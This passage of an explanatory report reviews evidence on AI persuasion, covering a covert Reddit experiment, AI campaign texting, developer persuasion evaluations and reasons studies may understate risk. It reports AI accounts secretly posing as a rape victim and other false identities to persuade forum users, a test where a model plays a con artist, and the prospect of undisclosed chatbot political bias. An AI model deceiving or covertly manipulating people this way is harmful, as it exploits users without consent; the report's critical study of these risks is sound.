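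The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of the three kinds of AI reply in the table and compared the results with those of ordinary users.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, tailored to the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, given only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
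| Ordinary users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI replies succeeded three to six times as often as human ones, but this comparison was not randomized. The AI answered only posts that required no knowledge of recent events, while human commenters chose where to reply and may often have put in little effort. The researchers checked that the AI's speed couldn't explain its higher success rate.

The AI replied to 1,061 posts, but the analysis includes only the 478 that were still on the forum when the researchers counted the deltas. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies had annoyed them, the success rates are too high.

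The experiment also doesn't show how many more people changed their minds because of the AI, since every post in it got an AI reply. Some of the people who awarded the AI a delta might have been persuaded by another commenter an hour later. The researchers could have measured the AI's added effect by leaving a random set of posts without an AI reply and comparing how many posters in each group awarded a delta to anyone.

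The randomized comparisons between the AI replies are more reliable. Tailoring made no detectable difference, which is consistent with the small gain from personal information in the large British chatbot study. The version trained on successful comments did only about half as well as the others. The training may not explain this gap, because that version used only GPT-4o, while the others used three models.

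Posters weren't paid and didn't know about the study, so a desire to please researchers can't explain the deltas. The experiment is therefore useful evidence that AI arguments can work outside a paid survey. But the posters had asked strangers to change their minds, and few voters contacted by a campaign have asked for that.

The accounts also used deception that an honest campaign couldn't copy. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that one posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Part of their success may have come from this false personal testimony. Reddit also limited the operation by hiding the posts of 21 of the 34 original accounts from other users within two weeks.

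Nobody on the forum had consented to take part, and its rules prohibit undisclosed AI. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers argued that an experiment with consent couldn't show how people react when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, as would be the case with a malicious actor. The forum's moderators replied that publishing the results would encourage more experiments on people without their consent.

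Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish, so the public evidence consists mainly of a short summary written while the experiment was still running. The university warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), but it judged the project's risks to be minimal, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

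### Trials of AI canvassing

Campaigns now use AI persuasion openly. The chief executive of Convos told KERA News that the company helped with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. The industry's growth is weak evidence that its product works, and no randomized trial of AI texting or calling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported an effect on votes.

Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election. The candidate the group favoured, Chris Taylor, won. Without a randomly chosen group of undecided voters who got no texts, nobody can say whether the assistant contributed to the result.

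Some related trials have measured other outcomes. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a social media chatbot meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people and compared its effects with those of in-person canvassing. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, some of whom used a nonpartisan AI voter guide during the 2024 election. Users rated the guide as accurate and unbiased, but it was meant to inform people, not persuade them to take a side.

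A campaign would struggle to test AI texting by comparing everyone it texted with everyone it didn't. In the West Virginia campaign example, the effect was about 0.09 points per person texted, even assuming a generous 5-point effect per conversation. If detecting a one-point effect takes 39,000 people in each group, detecting a 0.09-point effect takes nearly five million in each.

Randomizing after people reply would be far cheaper. Everyone would get the same opening text. Half of those who replied would then talk to a persuasive chatbot and half to one that discussed an unrelated topic, as in the placebo visits of canvassing experiments. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,600 completed follow-up surveys in each group. If one person in ten completed the survey, the campaign would need about 31,000 conversations in all.

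Vector Political, the Democratic texting firm, has already had more conversations than that, so the industry could run a trial of this kind. The trial would still rely on self-reported votes and would miss smaller effects. Detecting an effect of 1.3 points, as in the US presidential experiment, would take about 23,000 completed surveys in each group.

Turnout is easier to study because public records show who voted. Ordinary campaign texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. A trial that found higher turnout in the group texted by AI would show mobilization, not persuasion.

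### How developers and governments test persuasion

AI companies disagree about how closely to monitor their models' persuasive ability. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its main safety framework and said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers who sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

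OpenAI had earlier run a test with posts from r/ChangeMyView that needed no unwitting participants, because it used a downloaded copy of the forum, as the moderators pointed out to Retraction Watch. An OpenAI model wrote replies to old posts, and people rated them alongside replies by human users. In its January 2025 report on o3-mini, OpenAI found that the model's replies had about an 80% to 90% chance of being rated higher than a human's. These ratings measure only how persuasive the arguments seem.

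Anthropic's 2024 test measured changes in opinion, but Chen and colleagues object that it compared average results for AI and human arguments across different claims rather than on the same claim. If the AI argued more often for claims that people readily accept, it would seem more persuasive than it was.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have worked on large experiments with real participants, including a charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence. Most of the AI's advantage over the fundraisers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

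Chen and colleagues tested four models on immigration and the minimum wage in August 2025 and found that the models' ranking can depend on the instructions they receive. The figures are percentage-point effects averaged over the two issues.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
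| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

Of the four models, GPT-4.1 ranked second with one set of instructions and last with the other. A developer that tested only the instructions on which it ranked last could conclude that the model was relatively harmless, even though a user could make it more persuasive with a shorter prompt. All four models agreed to argue the assigned position in every conversation, so the test measured their ability to persuade, unaffected by refusals.

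Some developers save money by replacing human participants with AI. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another model to hand over money. The test can show whether a model will attempt manipulation, but not how a person would respond.

Simulated survey participants tend to respond more strongly than real ones. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate the American participants in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones but were much too large on average. Simulations could therefore help researchers choose which messages to test on people, but a forecast based on the size of a simulated effect would start too high. Conversations may be harder to simulate than the short messages in most of those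 experiments, because a model that has learned to be agreeable might be persuaded sooner than a stubborn voter.

The table sets out which questions each kind of test can answer.

| Test | Which model is more persuasive? | Is AI more persuasive than ads or people? | How many votes would it win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate arguments | Only which seems so | Only which seems so | No |
| AI persuades simulated people | A rough guess | No | No |
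| Survey experiment on opinions | Yes, for the instructions tested | Yes, if the same survey tests both | Only with the other terms of the calculation |
| Experiment on donations or petitions | Yes, for that action | Yes, for that action | No |
| Randomized trial in a campaign | Yes, if it is large enough | Yes, if it includes both | Yes, for similar elections |

### Why studies may understate the risk

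Most of the adjustments so far make a chatbot's effect smaller outside the study. Other differences could favor the chatbot, starting with the cost of recruiting people. Chen and colleagues calculate that a conversation costs $3.68 when people are recruited with unpaid Meta ads, and recruitment accounts for $3.63 of that. If people open the chatbot on their own, the only cost left is the 5 cents for running the AI. Chen and colleagues use the same price for one ad impression, so with equal discount factors the chatbot would cost no more per vote than the ad.

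NPR, citing the Pew Research Center, reports that about half of American adults use AI chatbots. That is around 130 million people, so a bias that changed the vote of one user in 1,000 would change 130,000 votes. This is more than twice as many votes as Chen and colleagues expect their paid Meta ad would change if it were shown to the same number of people.

Outsiders would struggle to notice such a bias. An experiment would need about 3.9 million people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 points, by the same arithmetic as before. There would also be no natural control group if every user had the same model. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that biases in chatbots' answers are hard to identify because companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

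Most studies also test a single conversation, whereas many people talk to the same chatbot every week. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 1 point and the effect halves every 19 days, as in the US presidential experiment if its decay was exponential. With one conversation a week, the total effect just after each conversation would level off at about 4.4 points. This assumes that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely if the chatbot repeats its arguments. But even if they were much less persuasive, they would offset some of the fading that makes single conversations look harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to AI.

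People may also trust a chatbot more after using it for months. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users form attachments to them, but note that a campaign would have to pay for this long-term use. Trust wouldn't necessarily protect users from false claims. In the experiments with expert debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

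Studies that measure only opinions also miss cases where a chatbot gets existing supporters to act, as in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A chatbot that could combine all the researchers' techniques raised the signing rate by 23.7 percentage points. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, so the effect on turnout would surely be smaller, but it would add to any votes gained by changing minds.

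Published results also lag behind the technology. By the time Chen and colleagues reported that newer models outperformed ads, several companies had released even stronger models. But persuasiveness may not improve at the same rate as general ability. If the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver, as the experiments with debaters suggest, then how much people are willing to read will limit that advantage.
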